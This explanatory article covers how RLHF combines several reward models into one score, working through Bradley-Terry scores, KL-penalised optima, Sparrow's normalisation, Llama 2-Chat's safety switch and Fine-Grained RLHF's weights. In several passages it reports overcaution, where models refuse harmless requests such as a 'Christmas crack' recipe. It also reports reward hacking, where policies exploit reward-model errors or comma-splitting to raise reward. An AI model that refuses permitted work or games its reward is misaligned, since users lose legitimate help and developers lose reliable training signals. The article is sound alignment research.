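# Fixed-weight combinations of reward models in language model alignment

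## How several reward models become one score

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of writing and then adjust it so that its responses suit its users. They commonly do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model under training is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

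People want a response to be useful, harmless, accurate and concise. A developer can train a separate reward model for each quality, but the training procedure maximises a single number, so the scores must be combined. The usual way is to multiply each score by a weight fixed in advance and add the results, an approach that *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes as widely used. How the combined score behaves depends on the units of the individual scores and on how the training procedure uses the total.

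### Scores from comparisons

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction, in which a small extra layer turns the network's final internal state into one number for a prompt and response together. The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that a judge chose and a response that the judge rejected. Nobody writes down a target score. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

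P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judges' choices. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a lead of 3 adds about 0.05 to this loss, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 3.05.

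*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) inverts the formula: the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that a judge prefers the first response, log(P / (1 − P)). A reward score therefore measures predicted agreement among judges, not how much a response helps or harms. If 95 of 100 judges prefer a recipe without a typo to the same recipe with one, the better recipe's score is about 3 points higher. The gap is also about 3 points if 95 of 100 judges prefer a correct dose of a medicine to a lethal one.

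The way developers collect comparisons can widen this gap between agreement and amount. In an early Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a slight but clear improvement counted as much as an enormous one. The results also depend on who judges, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. A model that predicts preferences can also badly misjudge quality. The study's reward models strongly preferred a fluent, subtly mistaken account of US presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. On ordinary data, though, the scores were fairly accurate as probabilities. Reward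 models trained on helpfulness alone predicted crowdworkers' choices about as accurately as the formula implies, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the usual training objective. Zero therefore has no special meaning on such a scale, and a harmlessness score of 0 does not mean that a response is harmless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) needed extra labels to make zero meaningful. Crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and training pushed the harm scores of unsafe responses above zero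 and those of safe responses below it.

### Why developers separate helpfulness from harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected two datasets. For one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers kept the datasets separate because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A flat refusal, for example, is almost entirely harmless but useless. Reward models trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would score near chance, so this result means that the two sets of judgements often favour opposite responses.

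Bai and colleagues still trained a single reward model on the mixture, but in one experiment they multiplied the harmlessness part of its loss by a fixed weight between 1 and 10. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. Many early policies were also poorly balanced and recommended therapy to any user who expressed the least displeasure. They attributed this to over-optimised harmlessness, since refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, and partly corrected it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

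Dai and colleagues give a different reason for separation, which is that it makes the judges' task clearer. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. A crowdworker who must give one overall verdict has to decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and may do so differently from the next crowdworker. Judging the two separately leaves little room for confusion, since the full answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. The developer, who now has two reward models, must then settle the trade-off by deciding how much each one counts.

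### The weighted sum and the KL penalty

With k reward models the combined reward of a response is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the scores and w₁ to wₖ the weights. Simply maximising R tends to end badly, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the two. The reward models agreed about the policy's progress up to roughly 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point the one in use for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors.

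Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving the policy away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log(policy probability / reference probability)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the policy gives high probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. Lambert's book describes this KL penalty as the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward.

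The full objective, average R minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. The derivation is short:

1. Multiply the reference probability of every response by exp(R/β), and divide by the total Z of these products so that they sum to one. The result is a new probability distribution.
2. Rewrite the objective in terms of this distribution. It equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the new distribution.
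3. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy equals the new distribution.

So, for any response y:

optimal probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in statistical physics and control theory, and concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

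Actual training only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm Bai and colleagues used, as one approximate optimiser for the objective. Bai and colleagues set their KL coefficient to 0.001 and said the penalty might be completely unnecessary. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. With β this small, the exact optimum would put nearly all probability on the top-scoring responses, so limits on the size and number of training steps were presumably the main restraint on the policy. The formula predicts which responses training favours, and in what order, better than it predicts their final probabilities.

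The derivation does not require R to be a sum of raw log-odds scores. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, apart from precedent and simplicity. They suspected a stronger penalty for bad behaviour might improve the worst responses.

### Two responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses. Response A scores 4 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, and response B scores 1 and 0. Dividing the optimal probability of A by that of B removes Z and leaves

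odds of A against B after training = odds before × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

The table shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of A.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | β | R(A) | R(B) | Factor for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | about 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | about 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | about 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | about 0.05 |

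With equal weights, responses A and B get the same combined score, so training leaves their relative odds where the reference model had them. Of 100 judges, 95 would choose A as more helpful and 95 would choose B as less harmful, and these preferences cancel when the rewards are added. The scores would tie whether A contained a rude remark or instructions for a poison, as long as the same share of judges chose B as less harmful.

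Halving the weight on harmlessness puts A ahead by 1.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than the other response by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. If these were the only two responses and the reference model produced A 20% of the time, the optimal policy would produce it about 53% of the time.

The third and fourth rows match because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, since exp(2R/β) = exp(R/(β/2)). Only the ratios of the weights to β matter. A developer can therefore require the weights to add up to 1, as Kim and colleagues do, without ruling out any results, as long as β can still vary. A list of weights published without β specifies the balance between the rewards but not how strongly training optimizes for them.

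The last row shows a strong preference for B, but A still has some probability. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so no finite weighted sum can eliminate a response that the reference model is able to produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any response is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times the reference probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) counts it as an advantage that every response remains possible, since this prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. It is a limitation for a developer who wants to rule something out. If the reference model gives a harmful response once in a hundred times, every alternative scores 10 points higher, and β is 1, the optimal policy still gives the harmful response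 about 460 times in a billion.

Lowering β makes such responses rarer without changing which response has the highest R. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-R responses the reference model can produce. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this is response A.

### What adding the scores assumes

A weighted sum rests on two assumptions about how the qualities relate. The first is independence, which means that the value of a gain on one reward does not depend on the level of the others. For example, a politer tone adds as much to R in a wrong answer as in a right one. A conditioned reward, which counts politeness only if accuracy has reached a set level, deliberately violates independence.

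The second assumption is a constant trade-off rate. A given loss on one reward can always be offset by the same gain on another, whatever the two scores are. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, a two-point gain in harmlessness offsets a one-point loss in helpfulness, whether harmlessness starts at −10 or −1. A combined reward can keep independence and drop the constant rate, for instance by passing each score through a curve that flattens at high values before adding.

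A weighted sum adds the same amount for every one-point gain in a given reward model's score, but under the Bradley-Terry model, equal gains can change the predicted share of judges who prefer a response by different amounts. Increasing a response's lead over a rival from 0 to 1 raises that share from 50% to 73%, while increasing it from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

Neither assumption stops a weighted sum from rejecting plainly inferior options. If a response C scores 0 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, B is better on both, so C has a lower total than B under any positive weights. A and B cannot be ranked this way, because each is better on one score. They lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can be raised without lowering another. Policies are compared by their average scores, and a policy that gives A and B equally often, averaging 2.5 on helpfulness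 and −1.5 on harmlessness, is also on the front. Changing the weights moves the preferred point along the front. The KL-penalised optimum falls slightly short of the front because it always gives C some probability.

It is hard to tell from the weights alone how far changing them will move the policy. The nominal weight is the number a designer assigns to a reward. The effective weight is the influence the reward has on training once its scale, its spread and any normalisation are taken into account. Suppose a second harmlessness model ranks responses exactly as the first does, but with differences twice as large, so that A scores −6 and B scores 0. A nominal weight of 0.5 now produces the tie that previously required a weight of 1. Such differences in scale can arise unintentionally, because judges agree more readily about some qualities than others, or because one reward model is under-confident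 and its scores bunch together.

The spread of a reward model's scores also varies from prompt to prompt. If every plausible response to a request for a soup recipe has the same harmlessness score, harmlessness doesn't affect how those responses rank, whatever its weight. Kim and colleagues mention a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, but gets a model that doesn't behave as intended.

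### Where the weights enter

Developers can apply weights in three places. The most direct is on the rewards, where the developer fixes w₁ to wₖ, trains one policy against the weighted sum and releases it. The worked example describes this case. Changing the weights later requires another training run.

A developer can also train a separate network on each reward and then take a weighted average of the networks' parameters, the internal numbers that determine their output. This technique is called parameter interpolation. Changing the balance between rewards then requires only a new average, but the formula for the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that an averaged network behaves like one trained on the weighted sum of the rewards.

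Finally, users can set the weights when the model is already in use. Some methods adjust the model's output as it generates each response, so two people can send the same prompt and get answers that balance the rewards differently. The user, rather than the developer, then has to find weights that produce the intended behaviour, usually without having seen how the model responds under other weights.

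## Sparrow and Llama 2-Chat: adding scores and switching between them

DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) and Meta's Llama 2-Chat (2023) both combined their reward models during training, so users could not choose the balance between them. Although far stronger models have since replaced them, both are still worth studying because their developers published the exact rules for turning several scores into one reward. Sparrow added its scores during training and multiplied them when choosing among finished answers, while Llama 2-Chat used one score at a time and switched between them.

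### Sparrow's two kinds of score

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, which was built from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow was designed to answer factual questions, using Google search results where they helped. The researchers divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, including bans on threats, financial advice and pretending to be human. In one task, raters picked the best of several responses. In another, each rater saw a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then reported whether it had.

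The two tasks produced two kinds of reward model. A preference model gives a response an unbounded Bradley-Terry score. A rule model takes a dialogue and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. One network covers all 23 rules, since the rule is part of its input.

Specific rules made raters' judgements more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters reached 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any of the specific harm rules, and 0.37 on whether it broke a general rule against harm. A classifier trained rule by rule also detected violations better than one trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. But using separate rules left the researchers with many scores to combine.

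### The weight hidden in the normalisation

During training, each of Sparrow's answers received the reward

R = normalised preference score + normalised rule score − length penalty − formatting penalty

The rule score is the probability that Sparrow followed a rule, averaged over all the rules. It lies between 0 and 1, while preference scores can range much more widely. Glaese and colleagues therefore normalized each score by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 kept the policy near its starting point.

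No weights appear in this formula, so the nominal weights are both 1. The effective weights are another matter. Write p for the preference score, r for the rule score, m for a mean, s for a standard deviation and w for a nominal weight:

wₚ(p − mₚ)/sₚ + wᵣ(r − mᵣ)/sᵣ

The means only shift every score by a constant, so they can be dropped. This leaves

(wₚ/sₚ) p + (wᵣ/sᵣ) r

The effective weight on each score is its nominal weight divided by its spread.

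Suppose there are 20 rules, preference scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the rule score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Breaking one rule outright lowers the rule score by 0.05, which lowers the reward by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Each preference point adds 1/2 = 0.5 to the reward. A response that breaks a rule can therefore tie with one that breaks none if its preference score is one point higher, which means that about 73% of raters would prefer it. Now suppose that later in training violations become rare and the standard deviation of the rule score falls to 0.02. The same violation then lowers the reward by 2.5, so the response needs a lead of five preference points to tie, which means that more than 99% of raters would prefer it. The trade-off rate has changed fivefold even though the weights are the same.

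This drift can be useful because it increases the penalty for a violation as violations become rare. But adding hostile prompts to the training data widens the spread of the rule scores, which reduces the penalty for each violation just when training is supposed to make the model more resistant to such prompts. And once nearly every response follows the rules, much of the remaining spread may be the rule model's error. Dividing by a small number magnifies that error.

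How much the rules count relative to preference also depends on when the scores are normalised, which Glaese and colleagues describe in two ways. In their main text they normalise the average rule score, but in their appendix formula they normalise each rule's score before averaging. With the appendix formula, if the 23 scores vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.21 (1 divided by the square root of 23), so the rules together would count for about a fifth as much as preference. They would count equally only if all the rule scores rose and fell together.

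Normalising each rule separately also gives each one an implicit weight. In the data for the rule model, raters judged that the agent had broken the rule against claiming feelings or emotions in 41% of cases, the rule against threats in 9% and the rule against legal advice in 8%. Yes-or-no outcomes at these rates have standard deviations of about 0.49, 0.29 and 0.27. If the scores during training varied in the same way, giving legal advice would reduce Sparrow's reward slightly more than making a threat, and about 1.8 times as much as claiming to have feelings, only because it is the rarest of the three violations. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes some newer methods that normalise over a group of answers to one prompt, so their divisor changes from prompt to prompt.

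The formatting penalty is much cruder. Sparrow's reward fell by a large fixed amount for any improperly formatted statement. When scores are added, a large enough penalty works almost like a veto, because no realistic gain in preference can offset it. But a program can check formatting with certainty, which it can't do for stereotypes or medical advice.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Glaese and colleagues also used the reward models after training. For each reply Sparrow could generate eight candidates, four with search results and four without, and show the user the best one. To rank the candidates they multiplied:

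score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − p̄))) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p̄ is the average preference score on a validation set, and r₁ to rₙ are the probabilities that the response follows each rule. The left-hand factor is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so it gives the predicted probability that a rater would prefer this response to an average one. The right-hand factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

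Multiplication is only moderately stricter than addition. In the table, a response is certain to follow 19 of 20 rules, and the probability that it follows the last one varies.

| Probability of following the last rule | Average | Geometric mean | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | about 0.95 | about 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | about 0.95 | about 0.63 | 0.0001 |
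| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

When the probability that a response follows one rule is 0.01, a violation is almost certain, but the average falls only to about 0.95 and the geometric mean to about 0.79. Neither is low enough to rule the response out. Under the geometric mean, a preference factor of 0.9 gives the response a score of about 0.71, which beats a response that follows every rule but has a preference factor of 0.7. Taking the twentieth root removes most of the severity of the plain product. The geometric mean drops to one half only when the probability falls to about one in a million, and a classifier trained on fewer than 15,000 dialogues can hardly justify that much certainty.

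The geometric mean can separate responses that have the same average. A response with a 0.95 probability of following each of the 20 rules has an average of 0.95, the same as a response that certainly follows 19 rules and almost certainly breaks one. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "profile aliasing" for this problem, in which a fixed sum gives different sets of scores the same total and training can't distinguish them. The geometric means are 0.95 and 0.79, so Sparrow's ranking formula would place the first response higher.

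The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the candidates. Ranking by Sparrow's product is therefore the same as ranking by a weighted sum of logarithms, with a weight of 1 on the preference factor and 1/n on each rule. The trade-off rate between the factors is not constant, as it would be in a weighted sum of the factors themselves. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 in the probability of following a rule lowers the sum of logarithms as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5, because each halves the probability.

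Both methods also give each rule less weight as the list grows. With 1,000 rules, one near-certain violation lowers the average to about 0.999 and the geometric mean to about 0.995. Glaese and colleagues expected hundreds or thousands of rules to require changes to the rule model's architecture, but the ranking formula would need to change as well. When they separately tested how well the rule model could detect any violation, they used a stricter method. They took the highest violation probability among the rules, so compliance with 19 rules could not offset a violation of the twentieth.

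### What the rules and the hostile prompts achieved

To separate the effects of the rewards from those of the training data, Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of the model, with search and reranking switched off. Training on the preference score alone made raters much more likely to prefer the model to a prompted Chinchilla with no further training, but it also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule score to the reward reduced violations, as did adding red-teaming data (hostile conversations and questions written by people or by another language model). The version with both had the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted model. The finished Sparrow, which also used search and reranking, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

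The red-teaming result shows that the choice of prompts can matter, not just the formula. Answers to an ordinary question barely differ in their rule scores, but answers to a hostile prompt differ enough for the policy to learn from the differences.

The rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice did not benefit. Glaese and colleagues suspected that they had too little data on these rules and that search results often supported the rule-breaking answers. They also noted that many of the people who compared responses had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly picked answers that broke them. If so, the preference score rewarded some violations, and the rule score had to cancel that reward before it could discourage them.

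A quality that no reward model measures effectively has a weight of zero. In a test of social bias, the right response to some questions is "I don't know", because they do not give enough information for an answer. Reinforcement learning made the model less likely to say so, and its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%. Its mistakes tended to follow stereotypes. The rules forbade stereotyped statements, but the rule model scored one dialogue at a time, so it could not penalise a pattern across many.

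### Why Meta trained two reward models

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They reasoned that a single model would have to pick the better response and also tell hostile prompts from innocent ones, and that the tension between the two goals might make it perform worse.

Each model did better than the other on its own subject. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model reached 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap on safety was small, and neither model did worse than chance on the other's subject, unlike Anthropic's single-purpose models. This is probably because Meta included some of each kind of comparison in both models' training data. Many comparisons were close calls.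 On the safety comparisons where annotators had marked one response as significantly better, the safety model agreed with them 94.3% of the time.

Meta's appendix gives examples of disagreements between the helpfulness and safety scores, which both run from 0 to 1. A clear explanation of how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 on helpfulness and 0.21 on safety. A refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 on helpfulness and 0.95 on safety.

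### The switch

A weighted sum would have added these scores. Touvron and colleagues used a piecewise rule instead:

- If the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Under this rule, the Ponzi explanation scores 0.21 if its prompt has a tag and 0.98 if it does not. The refusal about the cars scores 0.95 with a tag and 0.20 without one.

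On prompts without a tag, the threshold is the only safeguard against giving an unsafe answer a high reward. Touvron and colleagues report that on their safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and it flagged 55% of the unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55). At those rates, for every 1,000 unsafe responses, it would catch 550, miss 450, and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones. On untagged prompts, training would reward the missed 450 for helpfulness alone. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, and at 0.5 the safety model caught 90.4% of them, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

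The precision figure depends on how common unsafe responses are. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged roughly one safe response in 19. At that rate, on prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe, about nine flags in ten would be mistaken. The share of mistaken flags on everyday prompts is probably lower, because a safe answer to a hostile prompt is harder to recognise as safe than one to a gardening question.

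Crossing the threshold also changes the reward abruptly. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.149 if its safety score is 0.149, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.151, so a tiny error in the safety score can change the reward greatly. The reward can even fall when both scores rise. A response that scores 0.14 on safety and 0.05 on helpfulness gets 0.14, while one that scores 0.16 and 0.06 gets only 0.06. A weighted sum with positive weights always increases when both scores do.

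Meta rescaled the chosen score before using it. It first applied the logit, log(x/(1 − x)), which undoes the sigmoid that had mapped the scores to between 0 and 1. The logit stretches differences near the ends of that range, so going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 2.4, while going from 0.50 to 0.59 adds about 0.4. Meta then whitened the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

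Whitening sets an implicit weight here too, but in a different place from Sparrow's. Meta applied it after choosing between the scores, so it cannot change which of two responses to a prompt gets the higher reward. Like a change in β, it changes only how much the reward counts relative to the KL penalty. With the β of 0.01 that Meta used for its two smaller models, a gain of one standard deviation in reward could offset 100 units of KL divergence, compared with 200 units at the β of 0.005 it used for the larger models.

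### Refusals of harmless prompts

Touvron and colleagues admit that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far". To measure this, they trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety data, safety scores improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model more often refused legitimate requests over irrelevant safety concerns. These false refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, rising from 0.006% to 0.05%. On 210 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to look dangerous, they rose from 15% to 27%. The model misread a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe as being about cocaine, and would not explain how to make a "bomb drink" for a party.

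The appendix also gives both scores for responses from the different versions. The table below applies Meta's rule, before rescaling, to two of the appendix's prompts, one asking for insulting jokes for a comedy roast and the other inviting the model to play a character with strong opinions about pizza.

| Response | Share of safety data used | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward with a tag | Reward without a tag |
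|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast: jokes | 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Roast: jokes | 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Roast: refusal | 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Pizza: plays along | 50% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Pizza: refusal | 100% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Without a tag, the refusal to write a roast gets a higher reward than one set of jokes and a lower reward than the other, though the two sets differ by only 0.13 on safety. The pizza example is more worrying because the refusal would get a higher reward if the prompt were tagged, even though playing along is harmless and far more helpful. The reward for a tagged prompt penalizes a useless answer only to the extent that the safety model happens to score it lower.

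This suggests one way that false refusals could arise. Only the training prompts have tags, so the policy has to learn from a prompt's wording when caution raises its score, and words like "bomb" and "crack" are an easy clue. But Meta's experiment can't show whether switching between scores causes false refusals, because it varied the amount of safety data and not the rule for combining scores. Anthropic's early models were also overcautious, although they used a single reward model.

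### What the switch gives up, and what it needs

The switch removes the constant trade-off rate. Helpfulness cannot make up for any loss of safety on a tagged prompt, while raising the safety score from 0.2 to 0.9 on an untagged prompt adds nothing to the reward. The scores also stop contributing independently, because helpfulness counts only once the safety score has reached 0.15, which makes it a conditioned reward. Other methods can also stop helpfulness from offsetting harm. Dai and colleagues, for example, limit the average level of harm and adjust the penalty until the policy meets that limit.

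Ignoring safety above a threshold makes sense only if responses above it are about equally safe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), which tests a method that steers a model while it writes its answer, offers some evidence that they are. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe rose steeply as the safety score approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%, so higher scores did little to identify the remaining 10%. The paper acknowledges that its method depends on the quality of the safety reward model. Meta's switch does too, and it also depends on the tags.

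Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety remained in use after Llama 2-Chat, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) builds such a pair on Llama 3. Several later designs also apply rewards conditionally but try to reduce the incentive to refuse. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards refusals of malicious requests and penalises refusals of benign ones. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a prompt labelled harmful earns 1.5. For a prompt labelled merely sensitive, safety earns 0.5 and compliance another 1.0, so an unnecessary refusal loses most of the reward.

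*AUDITPLAN* (2026) makes the reward depend on whether the model correctly identifies any threat in a plan it writes before answering. A safe answer with a correct plan earns 2, while a safe answer with a wrong plan loses 0.5, so refusing everything no longer looks like the best policy. Conditions like these need checking for odd cases. For example, an unsafe answer with a wrong but properly formatted plan gets 0 from this part of the reward, which is more than a safe answer with the same plan gets. The design has to rely on its other terms, a weighted sum that includes a separate safety reward, to rank the safe answer higher.

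*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) bases the safety judgement on the response instead of the user's apparent intent. Its reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits indirect help, such as a safe alternative to the request. In OpenAI's tests, models trained this way were substantially more helpful than models trained to refuse, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends. This kind of reward doesn't require prompts to be tagged as dangerous in advance, but it still needs a reliable judge of how much harm a response could do.

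## Fine-Grained RLHF: three error types with fixed weights

DeepMind and Meta scored each response as a whole. But a long answer can contain a false sentence, a digression and a serious omission, and a single score doesn't show where the problems are. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) scored the parts of an answer separately and added the results with fixed, published weights. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, is now mainly of historical interest because they tested it on T5-large, a small Google model that was already old at the time. But the weights are simple enough to show how much one kind of error counts relative to another. Researchers also kept using the three reward models, for example in *Merge and Guide* (2025).

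### Three reward models at three scales

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. They then had it answer the remaining questions and paid 15 selected workers to mark the errors. From these marks they trained three reward models:

- **Relevance.** The model scores each sub-sentence, a stretch of text between commas or semicolons. It gives −1 if it predicts that the text is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and +1 otherwise.
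- **Factual accuracy.** The model scores each sentence. It gives −1 if it predicts a claim that the passages contradict or don't support, and +1 otherwise.
- **Completeness.** The model gives the whole answer one unbounded score, which it learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.

PPO receives each reward at the last word or word fragment of the segment concerned. Leaving aside any discounting of later rewards, the total for an answer is

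R = 0.3 × (relevant sub-sentences − irrelevant ones) + 0.5 × (accurate sentences − inaccurate ones) + 0.3 × completeness score

minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3. Wu and colleagues found the weights by trial. They fixed the accuracy weight at 0.5, tried values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two, and kept a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. They never had to decide how many digressions are as bad as one false sentence, but their weights imply an answer.

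### The exchange rate

Correcting a false sentence raises its score from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, or 1.0 after multiplying by the weight of 0.5. Correcting an irrelevant sub-sentence also gains 2, but its weight is 0.3, so the weighted gain is 0.6. One factual correction therefore counts as much as about 1.7 relevance corrections.

This rate is the same in every answer, whether the false sentence is the only one or one of ten. The rewards are also independent, so a relevant clause receives its 0.3 even inside a false sentence.

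The completeness reward model can output any number rather than moving in fixed steps, so we can't tell from its weight of 0.3 how many factual corrections a fuller answer is worth.

The rate of 1.7 applies when the policy repairs text without changing the number of segments. But the policy can also add or drop sentences, and each new segment adds its own reward or penalty. The table shows how much one extra sentence adds to the total, before completeness and the KL penalty, under the three relevance weights that Wu and colleagues later compared.

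| Added sentence | Relevance weight 0.4 | Relevance weight 0.3 | Relevance weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and relevant, two sub-sentences | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| True but irrelevant, one sub-sentence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| True but irrelevant, two sub-sentences | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| False but relevant, one sub-sentence | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| False but relevant, two sub-sentences | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

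With the standard weight of 0.3, a short digression raises the reward as long as it is true. A false sentence lowers the reward if it has one relevant clause but raises it if it has two, so splitting a clause with a comma can turn a net penalty into a net reward.

Longer answers also tended to receive more total reward. Before reinforcement learning, the accuracy model passed about 75% of the policy's sentences, and the relevance model passed about 51% of its sub-sentences. The average sentence therefore received 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 for accuracy and close to zero for relevance, so adding another sentence of the same quality would have increased the total.

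Rewarding every sentence doesn't have to favour longer text. In a separate experiment on reducing toxicity, Wu and colleagues scored each new sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. These changes add up to the difference between the first and last toxicity scores, regardless of the number of sentences.

### Changing only the relevance weight

Wu and colleagues tested whether the weights could control the policy's behaviour by training policies with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 while keeping the other two weights fixed. The table gives the results on the test set. Relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model classified as error-free, and accuracy is the share of sentences that the accuracy model classified as error-free.

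| Relevance weight | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

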